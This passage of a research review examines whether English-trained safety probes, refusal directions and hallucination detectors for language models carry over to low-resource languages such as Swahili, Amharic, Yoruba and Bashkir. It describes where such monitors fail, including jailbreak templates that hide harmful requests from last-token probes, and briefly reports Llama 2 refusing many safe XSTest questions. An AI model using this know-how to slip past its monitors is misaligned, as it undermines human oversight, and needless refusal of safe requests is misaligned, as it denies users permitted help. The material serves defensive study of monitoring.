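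The retained component for that direction, which is the average gap outside English as a share of the English gap, was 55% in Qwen, 62% in Aya and 27% in Llama. The loss was greatest in the lowest tier, the languages with the least training text, where the gap was close to zero in all three models. Not every language other than English showed a large loss. These percentages somewhat overstate transfer from English, because Ifebi and colleagues fitted the direction to the other languages as well.

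Swahili also had a gap near zero in all three models, including Llama, whereas Oppong and colleagues reported Swahili in Llama as the only case of substantial transfer. The two studies used different prompts and directions, so their disagreement does not show which is right, but it makes the exception seem less reliable.

### Localised wording and comprehension

The localised prompts in LoDNA test how well a literal translation reflects the way people write. Within each language, the displacement for literal prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 with the displacement for localised ones. Oppong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents the two versions as having similar meanings.

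The cosine is likely to be high because both displacements start from the same harmless average. For example, if that average is (0, 0), the literal prompts average (10, 1) and the localised prompts average (10, −1), the cosine is 0.98 even though the second coordinates have opposite signs. Some of the rewrites also changed very little. In one Swahili question about a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" was different.

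The retained component, which gives a more direct comparison, was lower for localised prompts in 10 of the 12 pairs, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points. Changing the language thus had a much larger effect than changing the wording, at least for questions that came from an English dataset. Prompts that local people wrote from scratch might differ more.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode harmful concepts in these languages, but that this information does not reach whatever triggers a refusal. Some of the replies suggest a simpler problem, which is that the models handle the languages poorly. Qwen mistook Twi questions for Wolof and answered in French, and Mistral's Amharic replies contained strings that are not words. For one harmful Swahili request, the main text describes Mistral as clearly understanding the language and intent, but according to the comment beside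 the example, it failed to understand the literal version and only partly understood the localised one. If a model cannot understand a request, its activations may contain little information about harm for any probe to detect.

Displacements are also only loosely related to refusals. Hausa had the weakest transfer of the four languages by the geometric measures, yet the models were most likely to produce a standard refusal phrase for Hausa prompts. The average probability was 3.6% for literal Hausa prompts and at most 0.23% in each of the other three languages. These figures are rough because they leave out refusals in other wording.

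### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova's experiment on Qwen2.5-14B used PolyRefuse, so it avoided the mismatch in harmless prompts. She computed a refusal direction from each language, removed it while the model answered prompts in every other language, and counted how many more harmful prompts the model then answered.

The raw counts can mislead. Qwen already answered 92.0% of harmful prompts in Tajik, so no intervention could raise that figure by more than eight points. Ivanova corrected for this ceiling by dividing the increase by the largest increase possible:

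corrected effect = (share answered after − share answered before) / (1 − share answered before)

Removing the English direction raised the share in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, only about seven points, but the corrected effect is 0.89. A corrected effect of 1 means the model no longer refused anything, and a negative one means it refused more than before. The table gives the corrected effects, several of which are calculated from the rates Ivanova reports.

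| Direction from | Effect in English | in Belarusian | in Bashkir | in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Directions transfer widely when they come from languages in which the model refuses fairly reliably, while directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language. However, the Tajik direction did have a considerable effect in Belarusian and some effect in English. The estimates of effects in Bashkir and Tajik are also imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for the Tajik direction in Tajik corresponds to a corrected effect of roughly −0.26 to 0.26.

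The top row matters most to a developer with only English data, and it is encouraging. Even in Bashkir and Tajik, the model's refusals depended on the English direction. But the model refused few harmful prompts in either language even before the direction was removed, and removing it cannot show how the prompts the model already answered would score.

The Bashkir direction may have failed partly because of the layer at which Ivanova measured it. She used layer 30 for every language, and at that layer the Bashkir and English directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine about −0.01). Their similarity peaked at around layers 35 to 40, while the similarity between the Tajik and English directions peaked at around layers 20 to 25. Some of the signal that seems to be missing at layer 30 could therefore be at another layer. Finding that layer requires data in the target language, so a developer who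 chose the layer using English prompts would miss it.

Translation is another possible cause. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she was least confident about Bashkir, which had the weakest results. Tajik is close to Farsi but uses the Cyrillic alphabet, so the model may know much of the language in a different script.

### Separation and the amount of training data

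If scarce training data weakens the signal, harmful and harmless prompts should form less distinct groups in languages with less data. Ivanova's silhouette scores follow this pattern: 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. The 95% confidence intervals for English, Belarusian and the two lowest-scoring languages are well separated, so the choice of prompts within the dataset is unlikely to explain the order.

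However, the score is less stable across models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, Wang and colleagues found that the English score was similar to the larger model's, but the Yoruba score was more than three times as high. A linear probe may still work even when the score is low.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly in low-resource languages than in English. The size of this shortfall correlated strongly with how often the models answered harmful requests. Using the shortfall to guide training cut such answers in low-resource languages to near zero. This suggests that separation matters for refusal, although the training may also have changed other things.

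Results for better-resourced languages complicate the role of training data. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, who did not work on OMNIGUARD, measured how well toxic and non-toxic sentences separate at a model's last layer. They compared models before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. These are the silhouette scores for four of their seven models, with the score before alignment first:

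| Model | English | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 → 0.32 | 0.04 → 0.12 | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.08 → 0.39 | 0.04 → 0.13 | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.04 |

Chinese had the lowest score in all seven aligned models, including Qwen, whose developers are Chinese, and Hindi scored higher than German in five. Neither result fits a ranking of languages by amount of text. The sentences in each language came from separate collections, so the Chinese ones may just be harder to classify.

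Comparing the same sentences before and after alignment avoids that problem. Alignment substantially raised the English score in all six models with both versions available, but lowered the Hindi score in four of them. Much of the English advantage therefore seems to come from safety training, which is mostly in English, rather than from the larger amount of English text in pretraining. A language with plenty of text on the web could still lack a strong harm signal if it has few safety examples. This evidence is indirect because the last layer is poorly suited to a multilingual probe and toxic sentences differ from requests for dangerous help.

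### Features that change their association with refusal

A direction can fail in another language because its components behave differently there. One informal forum post tested this in Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder of about 16,000 features. Its author translated harmful prompts into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish and checked whether the model was more likely to refuse when a given feature was more active. One feature was associated with refusal in English but with answering in Japanese. Dozens of others that predicted refusal in English had weaker or reversed associations with refusal in other languages.

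This is weak evidence. With thousands of features and a significance level of 5%, hundreds could appear to predict refusal in English by chance, and those would lose the association in a new language. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because GPT-4o-mini judged only the first 30 tokens of each reply and could miss a Japanese refusal that came after a polite preamble. All three languages are well-resourced, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of scarce data. A linear probe also adds up thousands of numbers, so it can still work when some of them change meaning.

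### Probes trained in each language

Distinguishing a lost signal from one that lies in a different direction requires a probe trained on the target language. Ifebi and colleagues trained one for each of their 18 languages. They paired each of 385 harmful English prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and similar length, for instance by changing a request for a letter that incites violence into one for a letter that encourages peace. They machine-translated both versions and tested each probe on prompts not used in its training.

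The probes' AUROC was at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, which include Hindi, Turkish and Swahili. In Swahili, two of the three models answered about 95% of the harmful prompts, so the models retained information about harm but did not act on it. This agrees with Aziz and colleagues. The probes did worse in the lowest tier, and in Yoruba and Zulu they were close to chance in the late layers of all three models. The signal itself seems to have weakened there, because even a probe trained on Yoruba could hardly detect it.

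However, the late layers are not the best place to look for the signal. Ifebi and colleagues took activations from the last token before the reply, where refusal strongly influences them, and Llama answered every harmful prompt in Yoruba. The activations may differ little there because the model was about to comply with both harmful and harmless prompts. Translation could also have removed part of the signal, since each pair differs by only a few words and a single mistranslation can make the harmful version harmless.

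How well the English probe works in another language also depends on the angle between its weights and those of a probe trained on that language. Ifebi and colleagues found that this angle was 40 to 65 degrees for the top tier of languages, depending on the model, and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest. Some of this is noise, because each probe had far more weights than training prompts. Comparing two probes trained on different halves of the English prompts would show how much.

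Ifebi and colleagues got near-chance results in Yoruba, but Aziz and colleagues' probe ranked prompts far better than chance in the same language on two of the same models. Aziz and colleagues used everyday instructions as their harmless prompts, whereas Ifebi and colleagues used ones that closely resembled the harmful prompts. Balani and Panda varied the harmless prompts while keeping an English-trained probe. They found that harmless prompts worded much like the harmful ones lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource languages but by less than 0.04 in high-resource ones.

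## Whether the result depends on the harmless prompts used in the test

A probe can get a high AUROC without detecting harm if the harmful and harmless prompts in the test differ in some simpler way. For example, if the harmful prompts are all short commands about crime and the harmless ones are all long questions about cooking, a probe can rank them perfectly using a shortcut, meaning a cue other than harm, such as length, grammatical form or topic. Harmless prompts that look unlike the harmful ones are called easy negatives because many shortcuts can tell them apart, while those worded like the harmful ones are called hard negatives.

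A probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts using shortcuts such as topic or length, and many of these remain after translation. A long question about cooking is still a long question about cooking in Swahili, so a probe could rank Swahili prompts well even if the model represents harm poorly in that language. Aziz and colleagues based their conclusion that the harm signal survives in other languages on PolyRefuse, which uses everyday instructions as its harmless prompts, so their result does not rule this out.

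### Shortcuts in English

A probe can rely on a shortcut as trivial as a full stop. Researchers often train probes on harmful commands from AdvBench and everyday instructions from Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier that checked only for this mark separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

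Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote a more demanding set of harmless prompts: 250 safe questions containing alarming words, with 25 questions of each of ten types. Some use a homonym ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech ("How do I make my wife explode with laughter?"). Others have a harmless target, such as a fish to be gutted, or a harmless setting, such as the game Minecraft. The rest ask about definitions, historical events, nonsensical discrimination, or the private details of public institutions and fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues then slightly edited these questions to produce 200 clearly unsafe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions, and they attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

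Probes trained on English do not always misclassify these questions. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation marks and fitted directions on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 small models. With harmless prompts from XSTest, the best method still averaged an AUROC of 0.975 to 0.998, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. Grammatical form could have made the prompts easier to separate, since XSTest consists of questions and AdvBench of commands. Balani and Panda cite this paper for a weak result on XSTest, but that result is for ShieldGemma, a guard model. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, ShieldGemma detected only 30.4% of harmful ones, even though its AUROC was 0.939.

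A probe can also rank harmful prompts above harmless ones well but catch few of them at a low false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the base Gemma-3 model and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. Compared with the instruction-tuned model's own direction, AUROC was only 0.057 lower, at 0.922, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested probes for malicious prompts on datasets left out of training and found that the two measures can move in opposite directions. In Llama, adding a suffix with an A-or-B choice that did not mention intent raised AUROC from 0.898 to 0.934, but the probe caught fewer malicious prompts at the 1% rate. If AUROC drops by a few hundredths in another language, a monitor with a strict false-positive limit could therefore miss many of the harmful prompts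 it catches in English.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, removed more of the shortcuts by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar wording. The main test has 70 such pairs in English. For five models, Schwarz fitted difference-of-means probes on ordinary prompt collections and compared them with text classifiers, which use the words or short letter sequences in a prompt instead of model activations.

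| Test | Activation probes | Text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary collections | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| AUROC on matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Harmless prompts in the pairs flagged | 68.6–98.6% | 65.7–80.0% |
| AUROC on matched pairs after training on other matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.954–0.955 |

Vocabulary alone was enough for a near-perfect score on the ordinary collections. The activation probes captured some information beyond vocabulary, because they scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83 to 93% of pairs. But the scores overlapped across pairs, so a harmless request in one pair could score above a harmful request in another. Even with a threshold chosen on other matched pairs, the probes misclassified 23 to 33% of the prompts.

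The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions, so XSTest is a much easier test in English than these pairs. Balani and Panda quote lower AUROCs, 0.590 to 0.690, from an earlier version of Schwarz's paper, which used a different set of 163 pairs. In the revised version, the main test is 70 newly generated pairs, and the loss is smaller but still large.

The last row of the table shows that classifiers trained on matched pairs separated new pairs almost perfectly, so the activations contained a distinction that the ordinary probes had missed. Text classifiers trained the same way also reached about 0.95, so the pairs still contain telltale words. Matching prompts makes shortcuts harder to find but does not remove them all, especially when the probe trains on the matched prompts themselves.

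### An English probe in nine languages

Balani and Panda tested transfer from English with both kinds of harmless prompt. Their easy test combines 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench with 250 harmless ones from Alpaca, and their hard test uses XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions. For each test, they fitted a logistic-regression probe on the English prompts, chose the layer with the highest English AUROC, and applied the probe to machine translations of those prompts into nine languages.

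Before running the models, they checked whether prompt length alone could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 on the hard one, which is barely better than guessing. They don't mention checking final punctuation. If their copy of AdvBench has the same full stops that Llorente-Saguer found, the easy test may be even easier.

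Their paper wrongly describes the 200 harmful questions from XSTest as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". Röttger and colleagues wrote them to be clearly unsafe. The numbers of prompts match the two halves of XSTest, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the labels.

The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. The translation score is discussed below.

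| Language | Tier | Translation score | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 100.0 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
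| Arabic | medium | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | medium | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the easy test, the English probe is close to perfect in almost every language, which agrees with Aziz and colleagues. On the hard test, it still works well in the high- and medium-resource languages but loses much of its ability to rank prompts in Telugu and Swahili, and nearly all of it in Amharic. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic in Qwen runs from 0.496 to 0.601, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The results are similar in two models from different developers, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to be the cause.

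Balani and Panda describe a steady decline from tier to tier. In Qwen, the average drop from the easy to the hard test was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. The three low-resource languages are clearly separated from the rest, but the difference between the high- and medium-resource tiers is less clear. In both models, the drop was larger in Mandarin, a high-resource language, than in Vietnamese, a medium-resource one.

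AUROC also makes differences near 1 look smaller than they are. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the hard-test results in Qwen imply a gap between the harmful and harmless averages of 3.9 standard deviations in English, 3.5 in French, 2.1 in Hindi, 1.1 in Swahili and Telugu, and 0.2 in Amharic. The gap in Hindi would then be almost half smaller than in English, even though the Hindi AUROC is 0.93. A threshold set halfway between the two averages in each language would wrongly flag about 3% of harmless prompts in English, 15% in Hindi, 29% in Swahili and 46% in Amharic. An English probe would therefore still make many errors on prompts like these if its threshold were recalibrated for each language.

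### Translation quality and tokenizer fertility

If the translation model garbled the Amharic prompts, no probe could separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones, however well Qwen represents harm in Amharic. Balani and Panda used one small model, NLLB-200-distilled-600M, for all nine languages. To check the translations, they used the same model to translate the hard test's prompts back into English, then measured how many short letter sequences the results shared with the originals. This measure, called chrF, is the translation score in the table, and identical texts score 100.

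Languages with lower scores tended to lose more AUROC, with a correlation of −0.75 in Qwen. Most of this correlation comes from Amharic, which has both the lowest score and the largest drop. Without Amharic, the correlation weakens to −0.46, which could easily be chance with eight languages. Telugu and Vietnamese have almost the same score, 68.6 and 67.6, but AUROC in Qwen fell by 0.208 for Telugu and only 0.019 for Vietnamese.

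This comparison is reliable only if the score is, and translating back with the same model can hide the errors that matter most here. Suppose the model translates "execute a plan" into Telugu with a verb that means only "put to death". When translated back, that verb may become "execute" again, so the English text would match the original even though the Telugu prompt now sounds violent. The resource tiers might even reflect such errors, because Balani and Panda call a language low-resource when the translation model, rather than Qwen or Aya, had little training data in it.

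They also considered tokenizer fertility, measured here as the number of tokens a model's tokenizer produces for the translation per word of the English original. In Qwen it ranges from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu, so a ten-word English question becomes about 11 tokens in Mandarin and 82 in Telugu. To separate the possible causes, they computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related when others are held constant.

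| Correlation with the drop in AUROC | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Tier, with translation score held constant | 0.695 | 0.709 |
| Fertility, with nothing held constant | 0.592 | 0.720 |
| Tier, with translation score and fertility held constant | 0.280 | 0.419 |
| Fertility, with translation score and tier held constant | 0.558 | 0.547 |

The first row is the main statistical evidence that resource level matters beyond translation quality. Balani and Panda report p-values of 0.038 for Qwen and 0.032 for Aya, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, these values don't account for the degree of freedom lost to the factor held constant, and nine languages provide few to begin with. Correcting for this raises the p-values to about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence is borderline even before controlling for fertility.

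Once fertility is held constant as well, the tier effect shrinks and is far from significant in either model. Fertility is also not significant when tier is held constant. Either could still matter, because text in languages with little training data also tends to be split into more tokens, and nine languages are too few to separate the two effects.

The Hindi result in Qwen is evidence that fertility alone doesn't explain the drop in AUROC. Hindi has slightly higher fertility than Amharic in that model (5.34 against 5.16), but its AUROC fell by 0.069 while Amharic's fell by 0.416. Balani and Panda treat Hindi as an exception in both models, but in Aya its fertility is only 3.93, less than half of Amharic's 8.06, so a smaller drop there fits the fertility explanation. Telugu has the highest fertility in both models but lost only about half as much AUROC as Amharic.

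### What else changed between the two tests

The tests differed in their harmful prompts and probes as well as their harmless prompts, although the study's title, *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, attributes the collapse to the harmless prompts. The harmful prompts changed from AdvBench's blunt commands to XSTest's edited questions, and Balani and Panda fitted a new probe on the English prompts of each test. The study therefore doesn't show how a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca would classify a question in Swahili about how to kill a Python process.

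The easy and hard tests also use different layers. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the easy test uses layer 13 and the hard test uses layer 23. In Aya, which has 32, they use layers 3 and 20. A near-perfect ranking at layer 3 suggests that the probe is detecting a superficial cue, since models have usually done little to combine the words of a prompt by then. Layer 23 in Qwen is late enough for activations to have become more specific to each language, and other English-trained probes have transferred worse from late layers. Some of the drop in performance in Swahili could therefore come from using too late a layer rather than from Qwen representing harm badly in Swahili.

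XSTest is especially hard to translate because some of its questions depend on English double meanings. For example, Swahili may have no word that, like "Coke", can mean both a drink and a drug. If the translator uses the word for the drink, the question is no longer a hard negative. Using the word for the drug makes the question harmful, so a high probe score would be correct.

This can explain only part of the collapse, however. Homonyms and figures of speech make up 50 of the 250 safe questions. In the worst case, all 50 would score above every harmful question, and AUROC would be 0.80 if the probe ranked the other 200 perfectly. Across the two models, three of the four results for Telugu and Swahili are slightly below 0.80, and both results for Amharic are far below it. It is also unlikely that all 50 questions would score that high. If they scored like typical harmful ones, AUROC would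 still be 0.90.

Other questions depend on facts that a model may not recall in every language. Asking for James Bond's social security number is harmless because he doesn't exist. If Qwen doesn't link his name in Amharic script to the fictional character, its activations may resemble those for a question about a real person. The probe would then misclassify the question even if Qwen represents harm equally well in Amharic and English. An English probe trained on XSTest may also have learned to treat names of games and characters as signs of safety. Schwarz's text classifiers show how much can be learned from such words in matched prompts, but Balani and Panda report no comparable vocabulary test for XSTest.

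They conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their results are compatible with that, but they trained no probe on any of the nine languages, so they can't rule out that the harm signal lies along a different direction in those languages. Similarly, Schwarz found that activations in English contained a distinction that ordinary probes had missed. Ifebi and colleagues trained probes on Swahili prompts matched in structure and got an AUROC of at least 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for the English-trained probes tested on Swahili here. The two studies used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that some of the loss in Swahili comes from training on one language and testing on another.

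Two probes can point in very different directions and still rank the same prompts well, so measuring the angle between English and Swahili probes would not settle whether the result depends on the harmless prompts. In four models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction fitted on the last token's activation with one fitted on the highest value each activation dimension reached anywhere in the prompt. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each had an AUROC of roughly 0.91 or more on the other's activations.

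### Evidence lost before the last token

Balani and Panda suggest that heavy token splitting may weaken the harm signal at the last prompt token, where they read it. Doda (2026) showed in *Before the Last Token* that harm detectable earlier in an English prompt can become undetectable by the end. Doda trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but between 64% and 87% of the same requests when Doda wrapped them in jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other misleading text.

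Doda then applied the probes to every token of the missed prompts. Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapped prompt in 279 of the 696 misses across the three models. In all 279, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request and a low one at the last token. In Llama, for instance, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, and the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

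Flagging any prompt with a high score at some token caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every safe question in XSTest. A high score at a single token is therefore weak evidence of harm, since a word such as "kill" can produce one before the model has processed the rest of the sentence. Doda got better results by modelling how activations change over the whole prompt. Doda fitted one statistical model to the sequences of activations in harmful prompts and another to those in harmless prompts, then checked which fitted a new prompt better. This method caught 97 to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6 to 15% of the XSTest questions, compared with 23 to 36% for the last-token probes.

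None of this involved other languages or unusual token splitting. Heavy splitting could make the problem worse, because the model has to assemble each word from more pieces and carry the meaning across more tokens to the end of the prompt. But in Doda's experiments, plain harmful requests kept high scores at the last token, so the loss came from the misleading text around a request. A Telugu question from XSTest has many tokens but no such text. The probe also ranked Telugu prompts almost perfectly on the easy test despite the splitting, using the same token position. If splitting matters, it must mainly affect the finer distinctions that the hard test requires.

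Schwarz provides some indirect evidence by inserting spaces or underscores into English requests, which also breaks them into more tokens. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the probe's AUROC on matched pairs from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and 0.721 with underscores. The model itself still picked out the harmful request in about 98% of trials, so it could still read the altered text. The drop was larger when the probe used only the last token. However, Schwarz gave the probe at most 64 tokens, and all the altered requests were longer than that, so the probe may have failed because it never received the end of the request.

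### An experiment to separate the explanations

Since the two tests differ in so many ways, an experiment would have to change one thing at a time. Taking Swahili as the example, each possible cause predicts that AUROC on the hard test will recover after a different change:

| Possible cause of the low AUROC | Change that should raise it |
|---|---|
| XSTest's harmful prompts are harder to recognise | use AdvBench's harmful prompts with XSTest's safe ones |
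| The layer is too late | apply the English probe at the middle layers |
| Translation changed which prompts are harmful | have Swahili speakers rewrite and relabel the prompts |
| The signal fades before the last token | use activations from the whole prompt |
| Harm lies along a different direction in Swahili | train the probe on Swahili prompts |

If AUROC stays low after all five changes, the most likely explanation is a weaker signal in Swahili. Several causes may also contribute at once, and each change would then recover part of the loss. To rule out shortcuts, researchers would have to run a text classifier on the same prompts and keep both prompts in each matched pair together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the training data could contain a near copy of a test question.

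Researchers could check the layer using existing data, because Balani and Panda already have activations from every layer in all ten languages. Native rewriting and a probe trained on Swahili would take more work but matter most, since no study has combined them with matched harmless prompts. Token splitting could be tested separately by forcing the tokenizer to break English words into smaller pieces, which changes the number of tokens but not the language or the meaning.

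Balani and Panda propose two other experiments. The first would retrain the tokenizer so that it splits Telugu, Amharic and Swahili less. The model would then need further training, which could itself improve its command of these languages. The second would add the English harmfulness direction to the activations and check whether harmful and harmless prompts separate again. Adding the direction shifts every prompt's score at that layer equally, so any improvement in the ranking would have to come from how later layers process the shifted activations.

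## Whether detectors of falsehood, deception and high stakes carry over

Transfer is hard to test with harm probes, because a small translation error can make a harmful request harmless. The truth of an answer is usually easier to check, since a place has the same capital whatever language the question is in. Probes for wrong answers can therefore help show whether English-trained probes have trouble only with harm. A hallucination is a false answer that a model presents as fact, and a hallucination detector uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is correct.

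### Detecting wrong answers in five languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four models (7 to 70 billion parameters) questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three sets of questions were about a place's capital, country or official language. Two more, on STEM and humanities, were multiple-choice and had no Urdu version. The detector, a small neural network with one hidden layer, reads the model's last layer as the model produces the first token of its answer.

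When Datta and colleagues trained and tested a detector in the same language, it still worked fairly well. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu, while the detector's AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.70. They conclude that performance in low-resource languages drops much less for detectors than for the models.

That comparison overstates how well the detectors held up, because a detector that guesses at random still has an AUROC of 0.5. The Urdu detector lost a third of its advantage over guessing, while the models lost about two thirds of theirs in accuracy. On the Bengali STEM questions, the two losses were nearly equal. The models' accuracy fell from 61% to 42%, where guessing gives 25%, so they lost 53% of their advantage. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.64, so it lost 48% of its advantage.

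These results don't involve transfer, which Datta and colleagues tested separately by training the detector on English alone. Each cell of this table gives two AUROCs averaged over the four models, first for a detector trained on the target language and then for the one trained on English. Except for capitals, the English-trained values are calculated from rounded percentage changes and could be off by about 0.01.

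| Questions | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.54 | 0.71 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.52 |
| Country | 0.88 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.60 | 0.83 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.56 |
| Official language | 0.86 → 0.67 | 0.84 → 0.54 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.86 → 0.52 |
| STEM | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.64 → 0.62 | – |
| Humanities | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.60 | – |

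The English-trained detector does little better than guessing on several of the Hindi and Urdu sets. A shortage of training data can't fully explain this, because one of the largest losses is on the country questions in German, a high-resource language.

The losses are much smaller on the multiple-choice questions, and the choice of layer may explain why. A model's last layer prepares the next token. In the multiple-choice sets, that token is meant to be A, B, C or D in every language, so the activations may resemble the English ones the detector was trained on. In the other sets, it is the start of a name, which is in a different script in Hindi. Datta and colleagues used the last layer because earlier work had found no benefit from other layers, but a layer that works well enough within one language can still be a poor choice for transfer. Averaging over the first ten tokens of the answer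 did not remove the problem, but that test also used only the last layer.

Paganelli and colleagues' English-trained probes for mathematics problems transferred better, and *Shared Doubt* got its best transfer from middle layers.

The activations still contained information about whether an answer was correct. When Datta and colleagues trained one detector on all five languages together, its AUROC on the capitals questions was 0.72 in German, 0.68 in Hindi, 0.71 in Bengali and 0.67 in Urdu, close to the detectors trained on each language alone. They illustrate the failure with an invented example in which wrong answers score around −5 and correct ones around 5 in English, but around 10 and −10 in Urdu. The scores separate perfectly in both languages, yet the English detector gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong. A complete reversal would give an AUROC near 0, whereas the values measured when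 the English detector is transferred are near 0.5. The English boundary is therefore more likely to be unrelated to the Urdu one than opposite to it, and in either case a new threshold would not help.

### From English to Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, also trained detectors on English alone. They measured how much a model's activations and attention changed from one sampled layer to the next, rather than using the activations directly, and added statistics on how confident the model was in each token. A small neural network then classified each answer from these measurements.

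They used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, an English benchmark built around popular misconceptions, together with Arabic translations. They also used HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hallucination. In the table, "Arabic" and "English" refer to the version of TruthfulQA used to train the detector.

| Model | Arabic TruthfulQA, trained on Arabic | Arabic TruthfulQA, trained on English | HalluScore, trained on Arabic | HalluScore, trained on English |
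|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Transfer ranges from complete in Phi-4-mini to worse than guessing in SILMA. The two models built or tuned for Arabic had the weakest results. Alansari and colleagues suggest that such models align Arabic less closely with English than models trained on a broader mix of languages. If so, better training in a language doesn't guarantee that an English-trained detector will work in it.

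The detectors were trained without Arabic labels, but the test was not strictly zero-shot because Alansari and colleagues used the whole Arabic test set to rescale each feature. They did this because Arabic measurements are on a different scale from English ones. A developer could do the same only after collecting a batch of Arabic answers. The rescaling removes any overall shift in a single feature, so the remaining losses must come from something else, such as features that relate to correctness differently in the two languages.

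In this study, changing the dataset mattered less than changing the language. Detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did about as well on HalluScore as detectors trained on HalluScore itself, averaging 0.70 against 0.68. The HalluScore figures are shaky, though. The Phi-4-mini detector trained on HalluScore had an F1 of 97.77% in every run, exactly the score it would get by flagging every answer if 197 of the 206 test answers were wrong. In that case, the AUROC would depend on how the detector ranked just nine correct answers.

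### French, Bengali, Amharic and mixed Hindi–English

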